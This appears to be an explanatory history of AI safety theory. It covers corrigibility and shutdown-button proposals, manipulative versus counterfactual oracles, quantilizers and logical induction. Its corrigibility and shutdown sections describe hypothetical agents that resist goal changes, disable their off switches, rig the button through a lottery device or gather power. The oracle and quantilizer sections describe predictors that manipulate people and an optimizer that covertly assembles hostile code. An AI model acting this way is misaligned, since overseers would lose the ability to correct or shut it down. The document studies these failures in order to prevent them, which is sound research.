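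A later forum post, *Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning*, identifies another drawback of comparing a successful change with a failed one. If people try to change an AI's goal and fail, the resulting world is a strange one, in which they may try again, try to shut the AI down, or panic because something extremely unlikely has happened. The post argues that the AI should instead be indifferent between people choosing one utility function and people choosing another, but the simple way of defining this indifference brings back the improbability drive.

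### Tegmark's question

Soares and colleagues had combined the two utility functions by adding a term. The physicist Max Tegmark asked Fallenstein whether the same failures would occur with every function, including non-linear combinations, that made an agent maximize *U*<sub>N</sub> before a button press and *U*<sub>S</sub> afterwards.

Fallenstein replied that the answer was either trivial or undefined. In this model, an agent's behaviour consists of a first action and a rule for choosing the second. The rule is uncontroversial, because by the second action the agent knows whether someone has pressed the button and can maximize the appropriate function. The difficulty is defining "maximize *U*<sub>N</sub>" before the agent knows this.

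Under one definition, the agent maximizes E[*U*<sub>N</sub> | no press]. This fixes its behaviour completely, so any other utility function that meets the definition leads to the same actions, including building the lottery device. The answer to Tegmark's question is then trivially yes. Under another definition, such as Armstrong's, the agent may behave differently. But someone must first decide which definitions are acceptable, and that decision can't be settled by a theorem.

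*Corrigibility* shows only that one design fails, although people sometimes speak of it as containing an impossibility result. A later post, *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility*, comes closer to what Tegmark wanted because it states its requirements in advance. One requirement, called "sane pure bets", is that if two actions lead to the same probability of shutdown, the agent should prefer the one with the higher expected utility. The post argues that this conflicts with a weak form of indifference to shutdown. Fallenstein's bet is an example of the conflict. The indifferent agent takes the bet even though it loses money on average by betting and the button gets pressed whether or not it bets.

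### Predictors with no reason to manipulate

Nick Bostrom called an AI that only answers questions an "oracle". These oracles are unrelated to the reflective oracles described earlier. In Fallenstein's example of a predictor that manipulates people, a tennis player is about to play ten matches.

The predictor must forecast a win or a loss for each of ten matches. The player normally has a 75% chance of winning each match, but sees the forecasts after the second. If they are all losses, the player becomes discouraged and loses the other eight. A forecast of ten wins would get 7.5 matches right on average. A forecast of ten losses would average 8.5, with 0.5 from the first two matches and eight from the rest. A predictor that maximizes its score therefore forecasts ten losses, which causes the player to lose the last eight matches.

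Fallenstein's solution was to separate the two ways in which a forecast *p* affects the expected score, E<sub>*p*</sub>[score(*p*, *O*)], where *O* is the list of results. The subscript represents the effect of the forecast on the matches, and the *p* inside the brackets is what gets compared with the results. The predictor should improve only the second. It therefore looks for a forecast *p*\* that scores at least as well as any alternative *q* when the world reacts to *p*\* in both cases:

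E<sub>*p*\*</sub>[score(*p*\*, *O*)] ≥ E<sub>*p*\*</sub>[score(*q*, *O*)].

A forecast of ten losses fails this test. If the player has seen that forecast, two wins followed by eight losses would score 1.5 + 8 = 9.5, which is more than 8.5. Ten wins is the only forecast that passes.

To explain the idea, Fallenstein imagined a second machine on the Moon that tries to forecast the matches but can't affect anything on Earth. The machine on Earth predicts the Moon machine's forecast and announces that prediction to the player. The Moon machine follows causal decision theory, so it treats its forecast as having no effect on the player and only tries to match the results. Some problems have no single forecast that passes the test, but a solution always exists if both machines can randomize, for the same reason that Nash equilibria always exist.

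Fallenstein didn't claim that the method was safe, because there might be many realistic cases in which the only solutions were manipulative. A commenter raised a more basic problem, doubting that "non-manipulative" has a clear meaning in some cases. Suppose you tell me which of two boxes I will take, and I take whichever one you name. Both predictions pass Fallenstein's test, and either one determines what I do. Researchers now study forecasts that influence their own outcomes as "performative prediction", and call a forecast "performatively stable" if it is the best one for the world it helps to produce.

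Armstrong thought the tennis problem had a much simpler solution. Before anyone reads the prediction, a random device has a tiny chance of erasing it. The AI tries to be right only in the cases where the device erases its answer. In those cases the player never sees the forecast and wins 75% of the time, so the best forecast is ten wins. Because erasure is so rare, people nearly always get to read the answer. This is a counterfactual oracle, because it predicts what would happen if nobody read its prediction. Armstrong and O'Rourke later developed the design in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017).

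A counterfactual oracle also has a definite answer to the question about the boxes, since it predicts which one I would take if nobody told me the prediction. Its users can measure how manipulative an ordinary prediction is by comparing the forecast if people read it with the forecast if they do not.

The design depends on what people do when they get no answer. If they panic, the oracle will predict the results of the panic. A commenter who had discussed the idea with Fallenstein at a MIRIx workshop suggested a chain of oracles. Oracle 0 says nothing, oracle 1 predicts what would happen if oracle 0 replaced it, oracle 2 does the same with oracle 1, and so on. The commenter thought that roughly three steps might be enough. A long chain would approach a self-confirming prediction like Fallenstein's, and nobody would know in advance which one.

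Another difficulty arises if several groups use counterfactual oracles at once. When one group's device erases an answer, people can still read the other groups' answers. Each oracle therefore learns to predict a world that the others influence, and together they may still make manipulative predictions. The groups could avoid this by using the same random numbers, so that all the answers disappear at the same time, but they would have to coordinate.

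Later work on performative prediction found a different solution for people who use forecasts to choose between actions, which is to have several predictors compete so that each gains only what the others lose. No predictor then has an incentive to influence the choice. Systems trained this way in a toy environment did not learn to steer decisions, though the method assumes that the predictors actually compete.

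### Low-impact agents and resource gathering

In several posts in the digest, Armstrong tried to make an agent less extreme. One was a design for a "satisficer" that would do well by one utility function while having little effect on many others. Another describes an AI whose only task is to build a second AI. The designers add random noise to the second AI's goal before switching it on. The first AI doesn't know what the noise will be, so it might build a second AI that pursues its goal only moderately and still works if the goal changes a little.

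Armstrong also looked for ways to make an agent act as if an unlikely event were likely. One of his ideas used the evil problems from Fallenstein's work on UDT. Since every decision theory fails on some problem, people might be able to keep a much smarter agent uncertain about something they themselves already knew.

The resource-gathering agent was a thought experiment about an AI that will learn its goal tomorrow. The goal is equally likely to be maximizing or minimizing some utility function. If the function counts paperclips, making ten today has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 0, so the agent has no reason to make any. But a machine that could either make or destroy a thousand paperclips would be useful for either goal. The agent therefore spends today acquiring resources and power, which are useful for almost any goal.

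Armstrong hoped that someone could "subtract" such an agent from an ordinary one, leaving an AI that pursued its goal without trying to gain power. A later commenter on the digest, apparently Armstrong himself, wrote that the subtraction idea "does not seem a good one" but that the agent had other uses, and that newer ideas had probably replaced some of the older proposals.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's proposal for limiting optimization, called quantilization, came with a proof of how much it would limit damage. LessWrong's *Quantilization* dates Taylor's forum post to 28 September 2015, and MIRI announced a paper on it two months later. The announcement gives the example of an AI that tries to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. Its designers left something important out of its utility function, and the harder it searches for profitable plans,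 the more likely it is to find one that exploits the omission.

A *q*-quantilizer starts with a base distribution, which gives the probability of each action if, for example, a person were choosing. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top actions that together make up a fraction *q* of the base probability, and picks one of these at random in proportion to its base probability. With *q* = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and with *q* = 0.01 it picks from the top 1%. As *q* approaches 0 it becomes an ordinary maximizer.

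Let γ(*a*) be the base probability of action *a*, and let *P*(*a*) be the probability that the quantilizer chooses it. The actions it keeps have a total base probability of *q*, so it divides their probabilities by *q* to make them add up to 1. It never chooses the others. Therefore *P*(*a*) ≤ γ(*a*)/*q* for every action. Now let *c*(*a*) be a hidden cost that nobody wrote into the utility function, which can be zero but not negative. Multiplying both sides by *c*(*a*) and adding up over all actions gives

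Σ *P*(*a*)*c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) Σ γ(*a*)*c*(*a*).

The quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/*q* times that of the base distribution, even if nobody knows the cost.

Suppose a human trader would choose among 1,000 plans with equal probability, and one of them would cause a crash that does $1 billion of damage. The trader's expected damage is $1 million. With *q* = 0.1, the quantilizer picks at random from the 100 most profitable plans. In the worst case, the disastrous plan is one of them and the quantilizer chooses it with probability 1%, so its expected damage is $10 million, ten times the trader's. If the disastrous plan is the most profitable, a maximizer is certain to choose it and does $1 billion of damage.

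Taylor also proved that no agent can do better than a quantilizer if it must guarantee such a limit for every possible cost. If an agent chose one of the trader's plans with a probability of 2%, it would exceed the limit of ten times the base cost whenever that plan was the only harmful one. It can therefore give each plan a probability of at most 1%. The most profitable choice is to give 1% to each of the top 100 plans, as the quantilizer does.

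The main objection is that the guarantee depends on how safe the base distribution is. Taylor worried that ordinary human actions might have very large long-run effects, both good and bad. For people, the benefits might roughly balance the harms, but a quantilizer could keep most of the harms, or multiply them, without keeping the benefits. The problem is worse for difficult tasks. If only one human plan in a million would succeed, *q* has to be about one in a million, and the guarantee then allows a million times the usual harm.

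The bound also weakens quickly if an agent quantilizes a series of decisions one at a time. With *q* = ⅛, the cost of two decisions quantilized separately can reach 8 × 8 = 64 times that of the base distribution, whereas quantilizing the pair together keeps the limit at 8 times.

In an extreme example from Taylor, an AI decides every minute whether to buy or sell one share, and the base distribution gives each choice a probability of ½. Another computer records the trades as zeros and ones and, after a million minutes, runs the result as a program. If the AI chooses its trades to spell out the code of a hostile AI, each trade is only twice as likely as under random trading, but random trading would produce the whole sequence with a probability of 2<sup>−1,000,000</sup>. An analysis that only added up the harm from each trade would miss this danger.

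Quantilizers may be hard to build too. An agent with *q* = 0.1 can draw a few dozen actions from the base distribution and pick from the best tenth, but sampling takes far too long if *q* is tiny. A commenter suggested protecting only against costs that another system could learn to recognise, and training the two systems against each other. This would be practical with existing methods but would give up the guarantee against unknown costs.

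A later critic argued that a quantilizer with *q* = 2<sup>−*n*</sup> performs about as well as a perfect optimizer limited to *n* bits of output. A quantilizer with *q* of about one in a million, for example, would be comparable to an optimizer with 20 bits of output. Since MIRI had already found limits on an AI's output unsatisfactory, the critic considered quantilizers a failure. This argument assumes that the base distribution favours strategies with short descriptions. If people almost never choose a particular short and dangerous program, a quantilizer based on human behaviour would also be very unlikely to choose it.

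LessWrong now describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. Its listed follow-ups include Vanessa Kosoy's 2018 work on quantilizing whole sequences of decisions, which is directly relevant to the problem of repeated choices, and a 2024 series on agents that aim for a target level instead of a maximum.

### Is the shutdown problem solved?

In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), Holtman claimed to have solved much of the problem that *Corrigibility* left open. The paper describes a safety layer for utility-maximizing agents of any capability and proves in a detailed model that the layer removes their incentive to resist changes to their goals. Yudkowsky, who had seen only the abstract, said he would be very surprised if the paper fulfilled its claims.

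Holtman later said that the technical problem was mostly solved and listed several papers with mathematical results. In Holtman's view, Soares and colleagues failed because they used a conditional probability where they needed a counterfactual. In the lottery example, if nobody presses the button, the ticket must have won, so the conditional expectation is $1 million. But if the ticket has lost and someone then blocks the device, the agent still has nothing. A correction based on this counterfactual gives the agent no reason to build the device.

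Critics replied that this was a solution for a toy world in which programmers can write down the agent's goal and identify the button in its model of the world. Nobody knows how to do either reliably with a system that learns its own model. Holtman accepted that people could only speculate about how hard it would be to make a real, very capable AI corrigible, but he was optimistic, partly because regulators might ban the most dangerous designs.

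Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, instead asked what people want from a correctable system. They defined "shutdown instructability" and proved that it implies appropriate shutdown behaviour, preserves human autonomy and avoids harm to the user. Utility indifference does not achieve all of this, because an indifferent agent has no reason to preserve equipment that it would use only during a shutdown, or to ensure that it receives the right instruction.

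The argument resumed in 2025 after MIRI's Yudkowsky and Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *“Intelligent” (Usually) Implies “Incorrigible”*, one of the book's online supplements, argues that corrigibility is difficult to define even in simple models, and that the real world will probably be worse. *Why corrigibility is hard and important*, by someone who worked on the supplements, says that MIRI's confidence that the problem was hard really came from its own attempts to solve it. MIRI had held workshops with mathematicians, including an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, and nobody had come up with a really good idea.

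One reader took this as a challenge and thought of a solution within minutes. Bob is walking through London to Tower Bridge and will earn £1 for every minute left before midnight when he arrives. Alice has a button that changes his destination to St Paul's Cathedral. When someone presses it, a device records Bob's location and adjusts his pay so that his expected reward stays the same. If he is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 from the cathedral, he gets an extra £10.

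Bob has no reason to press the button or to stop Alice from pressing it. He also can't profit by arranging for a press if his lottery ticket loses, because the device calculates his pay from his situation when the button is pressed, and by then the ticket is already worthless.

Abram Demski suggested comparing the idea with Armstrong's old papers. The idea turned out to be very similar to utility indifference with a known fix, so the reader withdrew a separate post about it. The reader still believed that the idea fully solved the narrow problem of switching between two goals at any moment, and wondered why the book treated the problem as unsolved when Soares had taken part in the original discussions.

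The reader seems to be right about the narrow problem, provided the programmers can specify both goals and calculate the adjustment, but the example also shows how little this achieves. The reader noted that Bob would not accept even a one-second delay to pass near both buildings in case Alice changed her mind. For the same reason, he would not stop to repair a broken radio, although Alice could not redirect him without it. If he sent someone else in his place, he would have no reason to give that person a radio. This simple design therefore still has a problem with the fourth requirement of Soares and colleagues, that the agent pass on its shutdown behaviour.

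Other commenters questioned MIRI's assumptions. Soares and colleagues considered only agents that maximize expected utility, which, given any two outcomes, either prefer one or are exactly indifferent. The critics thought the arguments that advanced AI must be like this were weak, so they saw MIRI's failure as little evidence that corrigibility is hard in general.

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes an agent that has preferences only between histories of the same length, meaning how long the agent runs before shutdown. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent maximizes expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is.

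Suppose an agent is equally likely to shut down after one day, earning $1, or after ten days, earning $10. For $1, it can disable its off switch and raise the chance of running for ten days to 99%. An ordinary maximizer disables the switch, because this raises its expected earnings from $5.50 (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10) to $8.91 (0.01 × 0 + 0.99 × 9). Thornley's agent ignores the change in probabilities. Disabling the switch would make it $1 poorer whether it ran for one day or ten, so it keeps the switch working.

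The proposal needs no correction term, but the agent would have to learn these unusual preferences in training. A commenter worried that the agent would still learn to overcome human opposition to its plans, since opposition makes plans of any length less successful. It might then treat shutdown as one more obstacle.

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, wants to make corrigibility an AI's only goal instead of adding it to another goal. According to Robert Wiblin's October 2025 interview with Harms, there had been essentially no experiments on this idea, and Harms was looking for collaborators to run some. Nayebi (2026) also treated corrigibility as a current problem, and restated the five requirements from 2015 at a workshop on machine ethics in Singapore that January.

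## Logical uncertainty and logical induction, 2015–2018

Utility indifference and quantilization both assume that an agent can calculate expected utilities. A real agent would often have to act before finishing the calculation, so it would need probabilities for mathematical facts it had not yet worked out.

Standard probability theory leaves no room for uncertainty about mathematical facts, because under its laws a statement cannot be more probable than something it implies. If the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7, because a true mathematical statement follows from any statement. A perfect reasoner would therefore have to be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) traces recognition of this problem back to at least 1950. One fix lets a reasoner ignore an implication until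 someone proves it, but this doesn't settle what the probabilities should be before then.

A sensible reasoner would give each possible digit a probability of about 10% and keep the ten probabilities adding up to 1, because it can know that the digit has exactly one value before it knows which. If a fast program could detect a pattern in the digits, the reasoner would learn to use the pattern. Once it had calculated the digit, it would give that value a probability of 1 and the others 0. A computer would also have to be able to run the whole procedure.

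### The Benford test

Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski started the first MIRIx group, in Los Angeles, in April 2014 to work on this problem. According to Garrabrant's *History of the Development of Logical Induction*, they gave up their first proposal because observing one logical fact could drastically lower the probability of another. In August they visited MIRI and discussed the probability of a distant digit. Soon afterwards, Garrabrant set the group a test case.

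Under Benford's law, the first digit in many collections of numbers is *d* with probability log<sub>10</sub>(1 + 1/*d*), so about 30.1% of the numbers start with a 1. The powers of 3 provably follow this law. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2015) used a fast-growing sequence of powers of 3, written 3↑<sup>*n*</sup>3. The first is 3<sup>3</sup> = 27 and the second is 3<sup>27</sup>, about 7.6 trillion. The third is a tower of about 7.6 trillion 3s, each the exponent of the one below, and nobody is likely ever to know its first digit. A reasoner passes the Benford test if, within a time limit, it gives the sentences "the first digit of 3↑<sup>*n*</sup>3 is a 1" probabilities that approach log<sub>10</sub>2 ≈ 0.30103 as *n* grows.

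A programmer could pass by writing 0.30103 into the code. The generalized test prevents this by requiring the right answer for every "irreducible pattern". This is a set of provable or disprovable sentences that a program can quickly recognise, and whose truth looks like the tosses of a biased coin to anyone short of time. Suppose the coin comes up "true" with probability *p*, and a program of *k* bits quickly picks out some of the sentences. Among the first *m* sentences it picks, the proportion of true ones must differ from *p* by less than

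*c* · *k* · √(log log *m*) / √*m*.

The same constant *c* must work for every program and every *m* from 3 upwards. The permitted difference shrinks about ninefold as the number of examples grows from ten thousand to a million. It is larger for longer programs because there are more of them, and some will fit a pattern by chance. Real coin tosses would meet the condition with probability 1. Garrabrant and colleagues assumed, without proof, that the Benford sentences also meet it.

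### A candidate that failed

MIRI's workshop in May 2015 set aside time for writing forum posts, and Garrabrant began a series there. The second post, *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, introduced the Benford test and a weak version in which the algorithm can use the fact that only its answers to the Benford sentences will count. On 22 June, Garrabrant (2015) described an algorithm that passed the weak test but probably failed the full one.

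The algorithm was based on Solomonoff induction. It drew programs at random, favouring short ones, until it found one that correctly answered every earlier question with a known answer. It then used that program to answer the new question. Garrabrant had expected this to work because a program that guessed "yes" to 30.1% of the Benford questions would do better on them in the long run than one that said "yes" at another rate.

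The mistake was to reward programs for getting a whole series of answers right together. Let *A*(*n*) be the *n*th Ackermann number, from a sequence that grows extremely fast, and consider two kinds of question:

- Does *A*(*A*(*n*)) start with a 1? The probability should be 30.1%.
- Is it true that *A*(*n*) and *A*(*A*(*n*)) either both start with a 1 or both do not? The probability should be 0.301<sup>2</sup> + 0.699<sup>2</sup>, or about 58%.

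The second question comes up much earlier in the list, when the programs can only guess, so they answer "yes" 58% of the time. By the time they reach the first question, they have calculated how *A*(*n*) starts, so each program has a reason to give the answer that fits its earlier guess. The programs therefore answer "yes" 58% of the time if *A*(*n*) starts with a 1 and 42% of the time if it does not, instead of the correct 30.1% in both cases.

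This example is a repaired version. In the comments on *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, a reader who had often discussed the problem with Garrabrant pointed out that the original also included questions about the first digit of *A*(*n*) itself, which might have let the programs coordinate their guesses so that the later probabilities were correct. Garrabrant removed those questions, and the reader agreed that the new version worked, though neither had a formal proof. Garrabrant believed that any method that scores programs by their correct answers and then samples them by score and length would fail in the same way.

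### An algorithm that passed

Garrabrant had already found an algorithm that passed in March 2015, but thought it "really hacky and ugly". To choose a probability for a sentence, the algorithm runs a contest between two short programs for each candidate *P*. The attacker names a class of sentences that includes the one in question, and the defender then names another. Among the sentences that are in both classes and have known answers, the algorithm finds the proportion that are true. The attacker does better when this proportion is far from *P*, and the defender does better when it is close. The algorithm penalizes longer programs on both sides.

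If the sentence is a Benford sentence and *P* is 0.5, the attacker names the class of Benford sentences. The proportion of true sentences stays near 30% whatever simple class the defender replies with, and the evidence against 0.5 grows as more answers come in. If *P* is 0.301, the defender can name the Benford class itself, and no attacker can find a part of it with a very different proportion. The algorithm outputs the *P* that best withstands such attacks.

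MIRI announced the paper on 30 September 2015 and quoted the forum series as background. The algorithm gives each sentence a single probability and never revises it, so Garrabrant and colleagues looked at the probabilities it gave to a sentence ψ, then to "not not ψ", "not not not not ψ" and so on, which all make the same claim at greater length. These probabilities approach 1 if ψ is provable and 0 if it is disprovable, but nobody knew whether they converged if ψ is neither. Demski's older algorithm did converge, to a logically consistent set of beliefs. The paper ended with the open question of whether one algorithm could combine the strengths of both.

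### What the forum published and what MIRI kept private

While Vanessa Kosoy worked on a rival approach, Garrabrant kept looking for a way to combine the two algorithms. In July 2015 he defined "inductive coherence", which requires a reasoner to respect logical relationships before it knows which sentences are true. For example, the probabilities of two claims that cannot both be true should add up to no more than 1. The idea was on the forum by August under its first name, "uniform coherence". A couple of months later, Fallenstein showed that a modified version of Demski's algorithm had this property.

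Another forum post, *Benford Test with Gaps*, mixed undecidable sentences into the test. No known algorithm could pass this version, and the post proved that a similar but stronger requirement was impossible to meet. The version with gaps was apparently the harder test that Garrabrant remembers devising in December 2015 and solving in January with a lemma that Jessica Taylor had proved for something else.

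Garrabrant made the main discovery in February 2016, while walking to work. He realized that passing the Benford test and settling on consistent beliefs were both special cases of one condition, which is that a gambler who sees the probabilities each day, bets whenever they like and starts with a finite amount of money should not be able to win without limit. He told Demski and everyone at MIRI's office. Taylor was the first to suggest using continuity, as in the work on reflective oracles, and by the end of the day she and Garrabrant had shown that probabilities meeting the condition exist and have both properties.

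MIRI's researchers then spent six months tidying the theory, and for much of that time they were unsure whether to make it public. When they published *Logical Induction* in September 2016, they thanked 13 people for comments and discussions, including Fallenstein, Christiano and LaVictoire, along with several MIRIx groups and MIRI's summer fellows, but did not mention the forum. The test, the instructive failure and the goal of inductive coherence had all appeared on the forum, but the criterion that joined them came from private work at MIRI.

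### The logical induction criterion

The criterion treats probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents represents a probability of 30%. The definition uses four terms:

- A deductive process is a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences, *D*<sub>1</sub> ⊆ *D*<sub>2</sub> ⊆ …. For example, *D*<sub>*n*</sub> might contain everything that Peano arithmetic can prove in at most *n* characters.
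- A market is a computable sequence of price lists, one for each day. Each list gives every sentence a rational price from 0 to 1.
- A trader is a sequence of strategies *T*<sub>1</sub>, *T*<sub>2</sub>, …. The strategy for day *n* determines how many shares to buy or sell, as a continuous function of the prices up to and including that day. The trader is efficient if a program can write out this strategy in a time polynomial in *n*.
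- A plausible world on day *n* labels every sentence true or false, makes everything in *D*<sub>*n*</sub> true, and respects the rules for "and", "or" and "not".

Let *W*(*T*<sub>1</sub> + … + *T*<sub>*n*</sub>) be the trader's net worth after *n* days if *W* is the real world. The trader exploits the market if the set

{ *W*(*T*<sub>1</sub> + … + *T*<sub>*n*</sub>) : *n* ≥ 1 and *W* is plausible on day *n* }

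has a lower bound but no upper bound. A market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it.

Suppose a market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and the deductive process proves the sentence on day 4. A trader buys one share a day:

| Day | Shares held | Cash spent | Lowest plausible net worth | Highest plausible net worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $0.50 | −$0.50 | $0.50 |
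| 3 | 3 | $1.50 | −$1.50 | $1.50 |
| 4 | 4 | $2.00 | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| 100 | 100 | $50.00 | $50.00 | $50.00 |

The trader never risks more than $1.50 and its winnings grow without limit, so this market is not a logical inductor.

A trader can make money without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose the market prices ten sentences, "this digit of pi is a 0" through "this digit of pi is a 9", at 8 cents each. A trader buys one share of each for 80 cents. Once the deductive process has shown that the digit has exactly one value, the shares are together worth $1 in every plausible world, even if nobody has calculated the digit. If the market keeps making this mistake with other digits, the trader exploits it.

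Traders' strategies have to be continuous because sentences can refer to their own prices. The sentence "today's price of this sentence is below 50 cents" is true and worth $1 at any price below 50 cents, and worthless at any other price. A trader that could buy below 50 cents and sell at 50 cents or above would trade at every price. A continuous strategy that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between. Reflective oracles avoid a similar paradox by randomizing at exactly one half. For a series of such sentences with a threshold of 80 cents, a logical inductor's prices approach 80 cents, so close that no efficient trader can predict on which side they will fall.

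### How the algorithm works

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor exists for every deductive process by constructing one from three parts.

The first part, MarketMaker, protects the market against a single trader. It reads the trader's strategy for the day before setting prices. A rule could raise the price of every sentence the trader would buy and lower the price of every sentence it would sell, keeping all prices between $0 and $1. Because the strategy is continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some set of prices stays the same under this rule. At those prices the trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it cannot profit in any world. MarketMaker searches for rational-number prices close enough to these that the trader gains at most 2<sup>−*n*</sup> dollars on day *n*, so its total gain never reaches $1.

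The second part, Budgeter, scales down a trader's orders so the trader can never lose more than a fixed budget. The third, TradingFirm, combines all efficient traders into one. It lists them, multiplies the orders of the trader at position *k* with a budget of *b* dollars by 2<sup>−*k*−*b*</sup>, and adds up the results. On day *n* it includes only the first *n* traders, so the calculation is finite.

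If any efficient trader could exploit the market, TradingFirm could too, because it holds a fixed fraction of that trader's position and can lose at most $2 on all the others. But TradingFirm cannot exploit the market, because MarketMaker sets the prices against it, so no efficient trader can either.

An example with only two traders shows how this produces sensible probabilities. Suppose they trade on whether a distant digit of pi is a 7. At price *p*, the first orders 100 × (0.10 − *p*) shares and the second orders 50 × (0.16 − *p*). At 12 cents the first sells two shares and the second buys two, so the firm's trades cancel out and 12 cents becomes the price. If 7s turn up 10% of the time, the second trader loses an average of 4 cents per digit. As the second trader's losses approach its budget, Budgeter shrinks its orders and the price moves towards 10 cents.

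### What a logical inductor learns, and when

Garrabrant and colleagues listed 17 properties that earlier writers had wanted. They designed the algorithm to have two of them, computability and resistance to exploitation, and ten more followed. Prices converge, for example. If a price kept moving from below 40 cents to above 60 cents and back, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. In the limit, the prices form a consistent probability distribution, in which every theorem has a probability of 1.

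A logical inductor can also learn patterns long before it can check them. For example, a very slow program might always output 0, 1 or 2, although no general proof of this exists. The sentence "on input *n*, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" is easy to write down for each *n*, but takes longer to verify as *n* grows. A logical inductor's probability for the *n*th sentence on day *n* approaches 1, even if running the program on that input would take millions of days. In the same way, it learns to give each possible value of a digit of pi a probability of about 10%, if no efficient method predicts the digits better.

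Logical inductors also trust their future selves, which agents that rely on proof cannot do because of Löb's theorem. Conditional on later giving a sentence a probability above 95%, a logical inductor now assigns it a probability of roughly 95% or more. The exact theorem accounts for sentences about the inductor's own future probabilities, where its future self may be predictably wrong.

Some writers wanted a reasoner to become certain of a general law after seeing all its instances. The logical induction algorithm lacks this property, and no computable procedure can have it and also settle on consistent beliefs. The algorithm is also far too slow to use, and it provides no way to choose which questions are worth thinking about.

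A more serious weakness is that nearly all the guarantees concern the long run. Changing the prices on the first million days would not stop a market from being a logical inductor. No one can calculate how long to wait, either. If a program could determine, for any theorem and any price below $1, the day after which the theorem would stay above that price, it could be used to find out whether any given sentence was provable, which no program can do.

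*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) is a short version of the theory of logical induction, presented at a conference on rationality and knowledge. Later discussion on the Alignment Forum suggests that the logical induction criterion could be weakened without admitting new algorithms, if algorithms must meet it for every deductive process.

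### The trollable mathematician

Demski's forum post *All Mathematicians are Trollable* explained a flaw in a simpler approach, which gives every sentence a starting probability and applies Bayes' rule whenever someone proves a theorem. A person who chooses which proofs to reveal can push the probability of an undecided sentence up and down forever without saying anything false.

Suppose a mathematician thinks that sentence *A* has a probability of 50%. A troll knows a theorem *B*, which the mathematician has not seen proved and considers 50% likely whether or not *A* is true. The troll reveals a proof of "if *A*, then *B*". This rules out the case in which *A* is true and *B* is false, which had a probability of 25%. The remaining cases had a total probability of 75%, and the one in which *A* is true had 25%, so the probability of *A* falls to one third. The implication holds only because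 *B* is a theorem, so it is no real evidence about *A*.

The troll can reverse the effect with another such theorem, *C*, by proving "if not *A*, then *C*", which brings the probability of *A* back to 50%. Each proof of the first kind halves the odds of *A*, and each proof of the second kind doubles them. Ten proofs of the first kind lower the probability from 50% to about 0.1%, and twenty of the second kind then raise it to about 99.9%.

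The troll never runs out of suitable theorems. If every theorem had a probability above 50% given *A*, every disprovable sentence would have a probability below 50%. A program could then separate the theorems from the disprovable sentences by calculating their probabilities, but logicians have proved that no program can separate them.

Logical inductors avoid the problem because they do not update by Bayes' rule. Their prices converge whatever computable order the proofs arrive in, since traders would profit from endless swings. This left open whether any Bayesian reasoner could do the same. In 2018 Demski posted a solution by Sam Eisenstat, another researcher at MIRI. Eisenstat's reasoner assumes that someone is drawing sentences at random, with fixed weights, and skipping any that contradict the earlier ones. It updates both on a sentence being true and on that sentence coming up next.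 If *A* has a weight of 2% and the earlier sentences don't rule it out, the chance that *A* will come up next is at least 2%, so the probability that *A* is true can't fall below 2%. The weight of "not *A*" sets an upper limit in the same way. Eisenstat's probabilities also converge, so Bayesian reasoning about mathematics can avoid trolling.

### Two obstacles to a decision theory

Logical inductors assign probabilities to logical statements but do not choose actions. In a 2017 forum post, Garrabrant identified two obstacles to building a decision theory on them.

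The first is reasoning sensibly about actions the agent does not take. Suppose an agent can take $5 or $10 and believes that taking the $10 would be a disaster. It always takes the $5, so no bet about what happens when it takes the $10 is ever settled, and no trader can profit by correcting the mistake. This is a probabilistic analogue of the spurious counterfactuals that arise in proof-based agents.

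The second is "logical updatelessness", the ability to act on the policy that was best before the agent worked out some mathematical fact. Suppose the predictor in the coin-toss problem uses a digit of pi instead. If the digit is even, it asks the agent for $100. If the digit is odd, it gives the agent $10,000, provided the agent would have paid had the digit been even. An agent that has already calculated that the digit is even gains nothing by paying, although agents that pay do better on average.

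Demski's *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* assumes a solution to the first obstacle and examines whether it would help with the second. The agent treats its problem as one in an infinite sequence and chooses from a finite list of strategies. At each step it calculates the average payoff each strategy would have earned so far. It keeps its current strategy unless another's average is higher by more than a small margin ε, which stops it from switching back and forth forever.

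The first ten decimals of pi are 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6, 5, 3 and 5. Seven are odd and three are even, so a strategy that always pays would have earned 7 × $10,000 − 3 × $100 = $69,700, or $6,970 a round, while one that always refuses would have earned nothing. The agent pays, even though it knows the current digit is even. Demski proved that such an agent's long-run average earnings come within ε of the best strategy's on its list, as long as these averages converge and the effects of early mistakes eventually disappear.

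The answer depends on the choice of sequence. In a sequence that contains only even digits, the paying strategy loses $100 every time, so the agent refuses. The agent may be in the same situation in both cases, and the theory does not determine which sequence is right. Demski compared this to the choice of a prior, and suggested preferring the broader sequence unless there is a reason not to. The agent also performs badly if a single early decision has permanent effects. Demski still thought the approach had "the right flavor". The 2025 work on UDT by Demski, Hsia and Rapoport did not remove the second obstacle.

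### Open Philanthropy's reviews

In 2016 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy had four of its own technical advisers and eight outside experts anonymously review three recent MIRI papers. Two of the papers were forerunners of logical induction. *Inductive Coherence* dealt with logical relationships between claims, and *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* with finding patterns when answers may arrive very late. The third was about a computer proof system that can reason about itself. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) quoted many of the criticisms and replied to them.

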